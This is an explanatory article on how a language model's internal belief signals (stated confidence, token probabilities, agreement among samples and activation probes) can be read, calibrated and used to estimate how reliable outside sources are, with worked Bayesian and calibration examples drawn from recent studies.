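# Using a language model's internal beliefs to judge how far to trust other sources

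## What it means to judge a source by one's own beliefs

A language model is a program that generates text, and most of its factual knowledge comes from the text its developer used to train it. When in use, it also draws on pages from web searches, the output of software tools, and messages from users, supervisors or other models. Each of these is a *source*, meaning anything outside the model that supplies it with claims. Sources contain errors, and there is rarely a set of correct answers to check them against. One way to judge a source is to compare its claims with the answers the model would have given without it, and to raise or lower trust in the source accordingly. Philosophers and psychologists studied this method in people before anyone tried it on language models.

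*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for an agitated adult. Without a source, the model answered 20 mg. When given the medical reference page behind the question, which lists 30 mg, it changed its answer to 30 mg. The researchers then altered the figure on the page. The model answered 45 mg when the page listed 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the page listed 3, 12 or 300 mg.

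Somebody who knows the right dose can mark these answers. A model at work has no such help, and on its own information the true page and the page with 45 mg look much alike, since each departs from its answer by a believable margin. The model's prior belief was good enough to stop a tenfold overdose and no use against a dose half as high again as the true one. (Distance from its own answer was not the whole story either: 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is.)

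Researchers call it a *knowledge conflict* when a source contradicts what the model would answer without it. The source may be a retrieved document, a tool's output or a user's instruction. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) counts all three as contextual knowledge. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, trace conflicts to outdated training data, honest errors in documents, and deliberate misinformation. Detecting a conflict requires first getting the model's own answer. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It asks the model the question with no document, once in free form and once as multiple choice, and treats agreement between the two answers as a sign that the model holds the answer firmly.

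Newer models still have this problem. Luo and colleagues asked five recent models questions that all five could answer correctly unaided, but gave them documents that argued for wrong answers. On every dataset but one, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases, and they flagged the conflict in only about a third of their responses.

### Confidence, reliability and the answer one should end with

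The olanzapine case involves three numbers that are easily confused. The first is the model's confidence in the claim before it reads the page. The second is the page's *reliability*, which is how often claims from that source are true on a specified kind of question. The third is the confidence the model should have in the claim after giving the page proper weight.

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.3, and a source then asserts that the claim is true. The source is right 80% of the time on such yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is correct. The probability that the claim is true and the source is right is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that the claim is false and the source is wrong is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The model should therefore raise its probability to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. This result uses both the model's initial belief and the source's reliability,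 whereas a procedure that returned 0.3 or 0.8 would ignore one of them.

The same calculation is simpler in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A probability of 0.3 is −0.85 in log-odds. The source, which is right 80% of the time, adds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the total of 0.54 converts back to a probability of 0.63. A source that is right half the time adds nothing, and one that is right 20% of the time subtracts 1.39. The size of the shift also depends on the number of possible answers. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compares models' reactions to hints with the log-odds shift that probability theory prescribes. In one of its tests, the hint comes from a predictor that is correct 25% of the time on four-option questions and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options. This is equivalent to random guessing, so the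 hint should cause no shift. A predictor that is 80% correct on the same questions should cause a shift of log 12, or 2.48, compared with 1.39 on a yes-or-no question, because its errors are spread over three wrong answers.

Here, *trust* means an estimate of reliability. A model's estimate can be wrong, or the model can have a correct estimate and fail to use it. For example, a model that repeats a tabloid's false story may have overrated the tabloid, or it may have rated the tabloid correctly and repeated the story anyway. The two failures can produce the same output but need different remedies. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, with separating them. Learn2Discern also exposes a weakness in any single rating for a whole news outlet, because an outlet's credibility varies with the kind of claim.

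### Checking against outcomes and checking against beliefs

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two strategies for estimating a source's reliability. One is *outcome-based trust*, in which the judge checks the source's claims against answers known to be right. The paper's example is a pregnancy test. Anyone who records the test results and later learns who was pregnant can count how often the test was positive for pregnant women and how often it was negative for the others. Those two frequencies make up the test's reliability.

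Outcomes of this kind often arrive too late or never. A model answering a question about a drug today cannot wait for a trial, and some claims have no agreed answer, such as the rival natural and spiritual explanations of one event that *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* uses as test material. The judge must then rely on *belief-based trust*, which means checking the source's claims against the judge's own current beliefs. von Sydow and colleagues illustrate this with a speaker who asserts that the Earth is flat. The listener should then think a flat Earth slightly more likely than before and the speaker less reliable.

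A single calculation can update both the listener's belief in a claim and their trust in the speaker. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann in which a reliable speaker reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. Suppose a listener starts with a 1% belief that the Earth is flat and thinks it 50% likely that the speaker is reliable. After the speaker asserts that the Earth is flat, the listener's belief in the claim should rise only to about 3%, while the probability that the speaker is reliable should fall from 50% to about 2%.

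People do something similar, though less drastically. Collins and colleagues had 131 participants rate a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after a claim. An expected claim (that plenty to drink is good for a severe cough) raised the rating by 0.45 on average, and an unexpected one (that valium is good for a severe cough) lowered it by 1.12. In a replication with 79 participants, the expected claim again raised the rating, but the unexpected one lowered it by only 0.2, too little to distinguish from no effect. The evidence that unexpected claims lower ratings is therefore weaker.

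Noor and Yang (2026) show formally why an improbable message should count against its sender. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, they give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. The request is so unlikely that a scam becomes the better explanation. They prove that a reasoner who trusts the source completely needs to consider only how much likelier the message is under one hypothesis than under another. A reasoner with doubts also has to consider how likely the message was in the first place, because an improbable message strengthens the suspicion that the source is not what it appears to be.

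von Sydow and colleagues distinguish outcomes from beliefs on practical grounds, while acknowledging that outcomes are beliefs too. Nobody observes a pregnancy directly, only a belly and later a baby, and someone has to trust that observation in turn. Keeping the distinction seems right, because a birth is far better established than the test result it is used to check. Their simulations raise a more damaging objection to judging a source by one's own beliefs. Artificial agents who adjusted their trust this way did no better than agents who kept it fixed, and slightly worse where the source was in fact much better than chance. When the agents had some prior knowledge, those who adjusted their trust did somewhat better than those who didn't, though errors stayed large over much of the range. A likely explanation is that agents without prior knowledge were judging the evidence by beliefs that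 had come from that same evidence. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, also found conditions under which no strategy for estimating the quality of evidence helps.

### What stands in for belief in a language model

Applying this to a language model requires measuring what the model believes, and it is debatable whether "belief" is the right word. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief per case could predict a model's answers. They asked models for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets, on each of 500 cases in each of three domains (screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments). They inferred the degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most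 capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weak models. So a capable model can be said to have beliefs, at least in the sense that one number per claim predicts much of what it will answer and decide.

A *belief signal* is any number used as a proxy for that degree of belief. It may be the confidence the model states in words, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, or the probability the model assigns to the words of an answer. It may also come from the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Researchers read activations with a *probe*, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) defines as a small classifier trained on the activations while the model itself is left unchanged. A probe can, for instance,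 learn to separate true statements from false ones. It is not always clear what a probe has learned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

A good belief signal is well calibrated and discriminates well. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and frequency, so that 70% of the claims held at 0.7 are true. *Discrimination* is how well the signal ranks true claims above false ones. Sarfati and colleagues explain the usual measure of discrimination as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A signal can have either property without the other. If 60% of a set of claims are true and the signal is 0.6 for every one, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate the true claims from the false ones. If it is 0.99 for every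 true claim and 0.95 for every false one, it ranks them perfectly but is far too high for the false ones. Discrimination may be enough to rank two sources on the same questions, but estimating how reliable either source is also requires calibration.

Neither property measures the *weight* of a belief, which is how much new evidence is needed to change it. A model may assign a claim a probability of 0.5 because it has no evidence about the claim, or because it has a lot of evidence on both sides.

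### The two conditions

Belief-based trust works only if the belief signal is informative on the questions at hand and its errors are not also the source's errors.

A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions and is right half the time will agree with a perfect source on half of them, and with a source that is always wrong on half of them too, so its agreement is no evidence of a source's reliability. A model that is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% reliable source on 74% of questions and with a 60% reliable one on 56%, provided their errors are independent. The method relies on this difference, so it works poorly when the model knows too little about the subject. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) tested a system that weighs a model's own knowledge against a document. It beat simpler methods where the model knew the subject. On questions of housing law, where the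 model was wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), while a model that just read the document scored 11.4.

When a model and a source disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Its size doesn't make up for missing knowledge either. Pham Van and Tran measured how far a wrong document shifted a model's next-word probabilities, and the average shift was almost the same whether the model had the right answer on its own (0.375) or not (0.367).

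A model's knowledge also goes out of date, which can lead it to distrust people who are telling the truth. Google's Gemini 3 had training data that ended in 2024, and according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the correct year. In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about the event. Both denied it, and Perplexity's answer attributed such reports to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the denials to the systems' failure to run a web search. In other cases, a model should give its own beliefs more weight. In May 2024 a search engine's AI answers recommended glue in pizza sauce based on a forum joke. Pham Van and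 Tran maintain that the underlying model knew better, and relying more on its own beliefs would have helped.

*Shared errors* are harder to notice because they look like agreement. A website's editors might have relied on the same faulty textbook that was in the model's training data. If the site is right on 80% of questions and makes exactly the model's mistakes on the rest, the two always agree and the site appears perfect. A better site that corrects the textbook appears worse. A source can also create a shared error if the model reads it before anyone has recorded the model's belief. On questions that two models had answered correctly unaided, Pham Van and Tran found that only 8.2% and 12.0% of answers were still right when the models were shown a wrong document, although they were free to use their own knowledge. A belief signal taken at that point would mostly have reflected the document.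 This is why we need a *closed-book reading*, a belief signal taken before the model has seen the source's claim.

The first step is to choose a belief signal and read it. The next is to check its calibration on a *known-answer set*, a collection of questions with independently verified answers, so that any available outcomes are used to test the judge. The readings that will judge the source are then taken closed-book, and the source's reliability is calculated from its agreements and disagreements with them over many claims. The next step is to decide how far to move towards the source on the disputed claim. The last is to test the whole procedure on questions with known answers that were not used to set it up.

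## Choosing and reading the belief signal

The four kinds of belief signal often give different numbers for the same claim, and they need different kinds of access to the model. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates three of them with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

Most studies measure how sure a model is of its own answer, but judging a source requires the probability the model gives to the source's claim. If the model gives 0.7 to its own answer and the source gives a different one, the model's probability for the source's answer could be anything from 0 to 0.3. A source that gives the model's second choice, at 0.28, should lose less trust than one that gives an answer at 0.001. The probabilities of all the likely answers are therefore worth recording.

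### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model a question, the answer options and its own earlier answer, and told it to pick one of ten confidence phrases, from "No chance" (a probability below 0.1) to "Almost certain" (above 0.9). The midpoint of the chosen range serves as the confidence value. The method works with any model that accepts text, and it requires one short reply per claim.

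A model's stated confidence depends on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. Each model expressed its confidence as a percentage, as one of five labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. The rank correlation was only 0.13 between percentages and labels, and −0.07 between percentages and choices (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so passing made sense only below a confidence of two thirds. Yet the models passed in about a quarter of the cases where they had stated 90% or more.

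*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy in the models it audited. Some replies contained no number that a program could extract.

Other results are far better. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an *AUROC* of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other. AUROC is the usual measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures rest on few cases. Rewording the request for confidence in the same answers also moved the numbers by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

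There is some evidence that stated confidence comes from a real evaluation of the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues took activations from Google's Gemma 3 27B at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same place after a high-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The request for a rating comes later in the text, so the model had already evaluated its answer before it was asked to. In small models, much of this information seems not to reach the output. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance.

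### Probability of the answer tokens

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses only the logits z of the four option letters:

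p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

The largest of the four values of p is the model's confidence in its own answer. The belief signal for a source is the p of the option the source chose.

If there are no answer options, one can ask the model whether the claim is true or false. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of "True", with and without a capital or a leading space, and does the same for "False". The signal is the "True" total divided by the sum of the two totals. If the "True" spellings total 0.62, the "False" spellings 0.28, and unrelated tokens 0.10, the signal is 0.62/0.90, or about 0.69.

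One can also multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a free-form answer, but long answers then look improbable whatever they assert. Keeling and Street calculate that 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.00001. Averaging per token corrects for length, but not for the way the model divides its probability among many wordings of the same claim.

This signal needs only one pass through the model and no generated text, but it requires token probabilities, which most deployed models don't expose. Where they are available, one can combine them with stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write its confidence as a decimal and reads the probabilities of all ten digits that could follow "0.". Each digit counts as the midpoint of its range, so 9 stands for 0.95 and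 7 for 0.75. If 9 has a probability of 0.6 and 7 has 0.4, the expected confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.87. A single written reply would have shown only one of the two digits.

It is not yet settled which of the two signals is better. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions, and which signal does better can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers are identical.

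### Agreement among repeated answers

The third method is to ask the same question several times with random sampling, group the answers by meaning, and count each group. If six of ten answers are Fincher, three are Quentin Tarantino and one is Sofia Coppola, the signal is 0.6 for Fincher and 0.3 for Tarantino. Researchers often summarise the spread as *semantic entropy*, −Σ p log p over the groups. It is 0 when all the answers agree, 0.90 in this example, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The method needs only the model's text output, but it requires generating ten answers instead of one, plus a way to decide which answers mean the same thing.

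Agreement among a model's samples shows how firmly it holds an answer, but a model can also hold a wrong answer firmly. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, distinguish a model that is "stably wrong", giving the same false answer every time, from one whose wrong answers are scattered. Only the first holds a firm false belief. A stably wrong model will judge an honest source that contradicts it with full confidence that the source is wrong. The samples alone can't reveal this mistake, because identifying a stably wrong answer requires knowing the correct one. Such errors are common enough to worry about. Meyer and colleagues took three extra samples per question and found unanimous support for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

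### A probe on hidden activations

The fourth signal requires access to the network itself. The procedure is as follows.

1. Collect claims with verified labels, true and false, on the kind of question the source will answer. The true and false ones should be worded alike, or the probe may learn the wording.
2. Run the model once over each claim and save the *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the network holds for each token after each layer.
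3. Choose a token position. The last token is a common choice because, in this kind of network, it is the only one that can draw on everything before it.
4. Reduce the saved states to one list of numbers, h, for each claim. This step is called pooling. One can keep the last token's state or average over all the tokens of the claim.
5. Fit a linear readout, p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), choosing the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for true claims and low for false ones.
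6. Repeat this for several layers, pick the best layer on a second set of claims, and measure its performance on a third.

The labels chosen in the first step determine what the probe measures. *InternalInspector I²* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using states from every layer at the final token. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, and on factual questions the best layer reached an average AUROC of 0.88. This high score shows that the classifier predicts consistency well, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

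Ghosh and colleagues also show why controls are necessary. They compared each probe with a simple classifier based only on which words the question contained. At the earliest layer where the probes became informative, the word classifier did as well or better in 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, so those probes may have learned which questions sound obscure. An early version of their software also mistakenly kept recording after the model had begun to answer, so the saved states included the answer.

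The best token position depends on the format of the question. In the experiment on stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues could raise or lower Gemma's rating by changing the activations at the line break after the answer, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Changes at the next token had no effect. In the multiple-choice questions of *Causal Evidence*, information about confidence was present just before the answer but absent at the end of the question, before the options appeared. It seems that the model has to process a candidate answer before its activations contain an evaluation of it. This suggests reading the activations at the end of a source's claim or directly after it.

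A trained probe takes little compute, just one forward pass and a small calculation. Its output still needs a calibration check and can change with the text placed before the claim.

### Confidence that drives behaviour

*Causal Evidence* gives the most detailed account so far of what these signals do inside a model. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four options. In the first phase, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded the models' stated confidence and token probabilities, and rescaled the probabilities to match accuracy on 1,000 other questions. They call the rescaled figure calibrated confidence.

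In the second phase, the models could decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its calibrated confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it would decline, and the effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or subject matter. An increase of 0.1 in confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to decline.

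A correlation like this could have some other cause, so in the third phase the researchers intervened directly. They averaged Gemma's activations over 25 confident cases and subtracted the average over 25 unconfident ones. Gemma had answered correctly in all 50, so the difference reflected confidence rather than accuracy. They then added or subtracted this difference from Gemma's activations while it worked on 500 other questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of them under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. A shift of probability between declining and the real answers accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how much confidence the model required before answering accounted for another 26%.

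In the last phase, the researchers told the models to answer only above a stated level of confidence. The models followed this instruction loosely. When GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was 80%, it should have answered whenever the required level was below 80%, but it declined half the time when the required level was only 46%. DeepSeek came close to the correct behavior, declining half the time at 76%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers had to use the most effective of 20 rewordings.

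In the same study, probes trained on Gemma's activations from just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence. Adding either measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other, so both appear to reflect parts of a richer internal state.

The signals were still not good at detecting truth. A probe trained to predict whether Gemma's answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.59. Calibrated confidence reached 0.62, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 62% of the time. After accounting for the two confidence measures, the correctness probe's output didn't help predict when Gemma would decline. Gemma therefore doesn't seem to have knowledge of its errors that it acts on but fails to report. The questions were deliberately hard, and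 Gemma answered 55% of them correctly. The signals may well be better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on ordinary questions.

The intervention helps explain how a signal can control behaviour and still be a poor guide to truth. Adding the confident pattern made Gemma answer far more questions without giving it any new information about them, and its accuracy on those it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Confidence affects behaviour through connections within the network, but it matches the facts only as far as training made it do so. A model that learned a wrong dose from a textbook will state it confidently rather than decline to answer. In all four models, stated confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet it helped to predict when the model would decline, even after accounting for calibrated confidence. A signal therefore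 has to be tested against known answers before it is used to judge a source, even if the model has been shown to act on it.

### Whether the signals are beliefs

Philosophers use the word *credence* for a degree of belief. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean this literally. On this reading, a model's credence is a mental state that helps cause its behaviour, as a person's does. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such states, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if the states exist, the usual ways of measuring them might be wrong.

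Keeling and Street object to stated confidence because the model picks each reply partly at random, so the number it gives is one of several it could have given. Repeated sampling reduces this problem, but the results then depend on settings that the user controls. One is *temperature*, which divides the logits before the model converts them into probabilities. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1, that probability becomes 0.84 at temperature 0.5 and 0.60 at temperature 2. Another common setting restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, and a strict enough limit makes any model give the same answer every time. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from all tokens at temperature 1, because that reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. Even then, they see no established reason why the spread of answers should match a credence.

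A different problem with token probabilities is that they apply to words, whereas credences apply to claims. If we ask the model whether a claim is true, the probability of "Yes" alone understates its credence, because "sure" and "absolutely" also express agreement. The sum for all affirmative words is still too low, because some probability goes to irrelevant words. We could divide that sum by the total probability of affirmative and negative words, but this leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which express other attitudes. The result also depends on how we word the question.

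Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *Are Language Models Rational?* They hold that a belief differs from other mental states because it is defective if false. A model trained only to predict text has no such states, because its internal states are not defective as long as they predict the text, true or not. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, and then the model may have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge as a weak point that human raters reward what they believe is true, even when it is false.

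A model with beliefs would also be subject to *coherence norms*, such as the rule that its credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues rely here on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whichever claims are true. For example, if a model gives 0.6 to both a claim and its negation, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever of the two is true. If it gives 0.5 to each, they add up to 0.50, so the coherent credences are more accurate.

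They propose measuring credence as the probability of an affirmative answer divided by the total probability of affirmative and negative answers, the same calculation that gave 0.69 above. They exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure" so that one can later test whether a model uses them when its credence is high. This reasonably answers the objection about "probably", but it doesn't address rewording. They also concede that the ratio captures only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that can lie.

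The evidence for belief-like states has improved since both papers appeared. Keeling and Street wanted states that explain behaviour, and some were found by intervening on Gemma. Smolin and Wilder also predicted many of a model's answers from one number per case, which is further evidence for such states. It is less clear that any particular reading captures the model's belief. Stated and calibrated confidence correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43 across the four models in *Causal Evidence*, and each helped to predict behaviour separately, so a model may have no single number that represents its belief.

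The procedure doesn't require the model to have beliefs. Keeling and Street grant that, for someone who only wants well-calibrated probabilities, it doesn't matter whether they reflect an underlying credence. The procedure needs a fixed method that gives every claim a number, is informative about the truth on the relevant subject, and doesn't use the source being judged. The sceptics' objections are still good practical reasons to fix the temperature and sampling limits, average over several wordings of the question, and check whether the numbers for a claim and its negation add up to about 1.

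### Which signal for which purpose

| Signal | Access needed | Cost per claim | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | One short reply | Closed models, quick screening | Changes with the wording of the request |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | One pass | Grading many claims in a fixed format | Depends on the wording of the question |
| Agreement | Text and sampling settings | About ten answers | Open-ended questions | Unanimous on firm mistakes |
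| Probe | Internal activations and labelled claims | One pass, after training | Checking large numbers of claims with an open model | May learn surface features of the question |

Ghosh and colleagues compared three of these signals (stated confidence, agreement between samples, and a probe) on the same 842 questions, after calibrating them. Stated confidence had the smallest calibration error, but mainly because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. It separated right answers from wrong ones about half as well as agreement did, with the probe in between. Agreement also had the lowest squared error (0.147, compared with 0.152 for the probe and 0.171 for stated confidence). Meyer and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did, with an AUROC of over 0.93 compared with 0.77 and 0.79. The two results may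 not conflict, because Meyer and colleagues took only three extra samples where Ghosh and colleagues took ten, and tested models that made far fewer errors.

Token probability is the natural first choice for judging a source where the provider exposes it, because it can score the source's answer even when the model would rarely give that answer itself. Agreement across ten samples can't distinguish a probability of 0.03 from one of 0.0001. With a closed model, the choice between agreement and stated confidence should be based on how well each performs on the known-answer set. Combining the two may not be worth the effort, since Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from adding agreement to stated confidence. A probe is worth training only if it outperforms a classifier that uses only the words. Stated confidence and token probability work better together than alone for a different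 purpose, predicting whether a model will answer or decline.

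## Checking that the signal is calibrated

A reading of 0.9 means little until someone has counted how often the claims that receive 0.9 are true. The check has five steps.

1. Collect questions on the topics the source writes about, and establish the answers without relying on the source or the model.
2. Turn each question into one claim, picking the answer at random from the candidates. Picking right answers more often would distort the counts. A model that gives 0.25 to each of four options is perfectly calibrated, but it would look underconfident if half the claims in the set were true.
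3. Read the signal for each claim with the same wording, settings and prompt as for the source's claims later.
4. Group the claims by confidence and count the true ones in each group.
5. Calculate the three measures below and correct the scale if it is off.

The fourth step produces a *reliability table*. This invented one covers 100 claims from yes-or-no questions:

| Confidence | Claims | True claims | Share true | Gap |
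|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The model is overconfident in both directions. Claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are true only 70% of the time, and claims to which it assigns a probability near 0 are true 30% of the time.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. With n_b claims in group b and N claims in total:

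ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |share true in b − confidence in b|

The example gives 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.14.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A true claim given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a false one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes dominate. The example scores 0.25, the same as giving every claim 0.5.

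AUROC, the measure of discrimination, compares every true claim with every false one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the true claim has higher confidence + half the ties) / (true claims × false claims)

The example has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, and the top line comes to 1,690, so the AUROC is 0.68.

Researchers report ECE most often, but it is easy to misread because a signal that gave every claim in the example an uninformative 0.5 would have an ECE of 0. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure called log loss. It also warns that ECE depends on where the boundaries between groups are drawn. Small test sets also inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated signal tested on 100 claims, grouped as above, would still have an ECE of about 0.06 on average by chance.

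### Rescaling the signal

One can correct a biased scale by replacing each confidence value with the frequency at which claims given that value are true. In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.70, 0.6 becomes 0.55, 0.4 becomes 0.45 and 0.1 becomes 0.30.

| Signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.68 |
| Rescaled | 0 | 0.225 | 0.68 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

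The AUROC stays the same because the correction doesn't change the order of the claims. The 21 true claims and 9 false ones that shared a confidence of 0.9 now share a confidence of 0.70. That matches the fraction that are true, but it still doesn't separate the true claims from the false ones. The ECE of 0 is also too optimistic, because we fitted the correction to the same claims we tested it on. A fair test needs claims that weren't used to fit it.

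Two common ways to fit a correction are *Platt scaling*, which multiplies the log-odds of the signal by one constant and adds another, and *isotonic regression*, which fits a step function that never decreases as confidence rises. Isotonic regression can follow an irregular bias, but it needs more data. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates uncertainty for models with closed internals, tried both on subjects its estimator had never seen. With about 100 labelled examples from the new subject, Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.080. Neither restored the discrimination lost in the move to a new subject. For mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 examples helped substantially. The known-answer set can therefore be fairly small if it is used only to correct the scale.

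The questions used to fit a correction have to come from the subject where it will be used. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted an isotonic correction to the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B, an open model, on trivia questions. On other questions from the same collection, the correction reduced ECE from 0.178 to 0.013, and AUROC stayed at 0.825. On three other collections of factual questions, it only reduced ECE from 0.542 to 0.274. The model answered 73% of the trivia questions correctly but only 26% of the questions in those three collections, so its corrected confidence was still far too high there.

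### Probes compared with stated confidence

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues tested whether a model's activations give better calibrated confidence than its words. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis had trained further to predict news events. Each prompt contained a question, such as where a court hearing would take place, and usually five news articles. The model reasoned in writing, gave an answer and stated a probability. In the main test, the model attempted each of 302 questions ten times, and another language model judged whether its answers were right.

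The researchers trained probes on all 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning, with three kinds of pooling: a plain average over the tokens; attention pooling, which learns which tokens to weight more heavily; and covariance pooling, which records which features of the activations rise and fall together across the text. The attention probes ranked answers well but were overconfident. The covariance probes ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated, so the researchers chose a covariance probe that reads layer 21 at a point near the end of the reasoning.

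This probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When stated confidence was 0.93, the model was right 70% of the time, and when it was 0.75, the model was right 44% of the time. The probe also had a lower ECE than stated confidence on sports questions (0.064 against 0.089) and on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage (0.140 against 0.178), both of which differed from its training data.

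The probe and stated confidence ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe had learned from tens of thousands of graded forecasts, while stated confidence was used uncorrected. Rescaling stated confidence might have closed much of the calibration gap with far less work, so the probe's advantage is less impressive than it looks.

Probes had a clearer advantage on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. Their ECE was 0.054 compared with 0.287 on the first model and 0.102 compared with 0.255 on the second, and their AUROC was about 0.1 higher on both. But GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer during the reasoning, where the probe could detect it. On the 423 forecasts without such a draft, the probe's lead in AUROC shrank to 0.055, with a margin of error that included zero.

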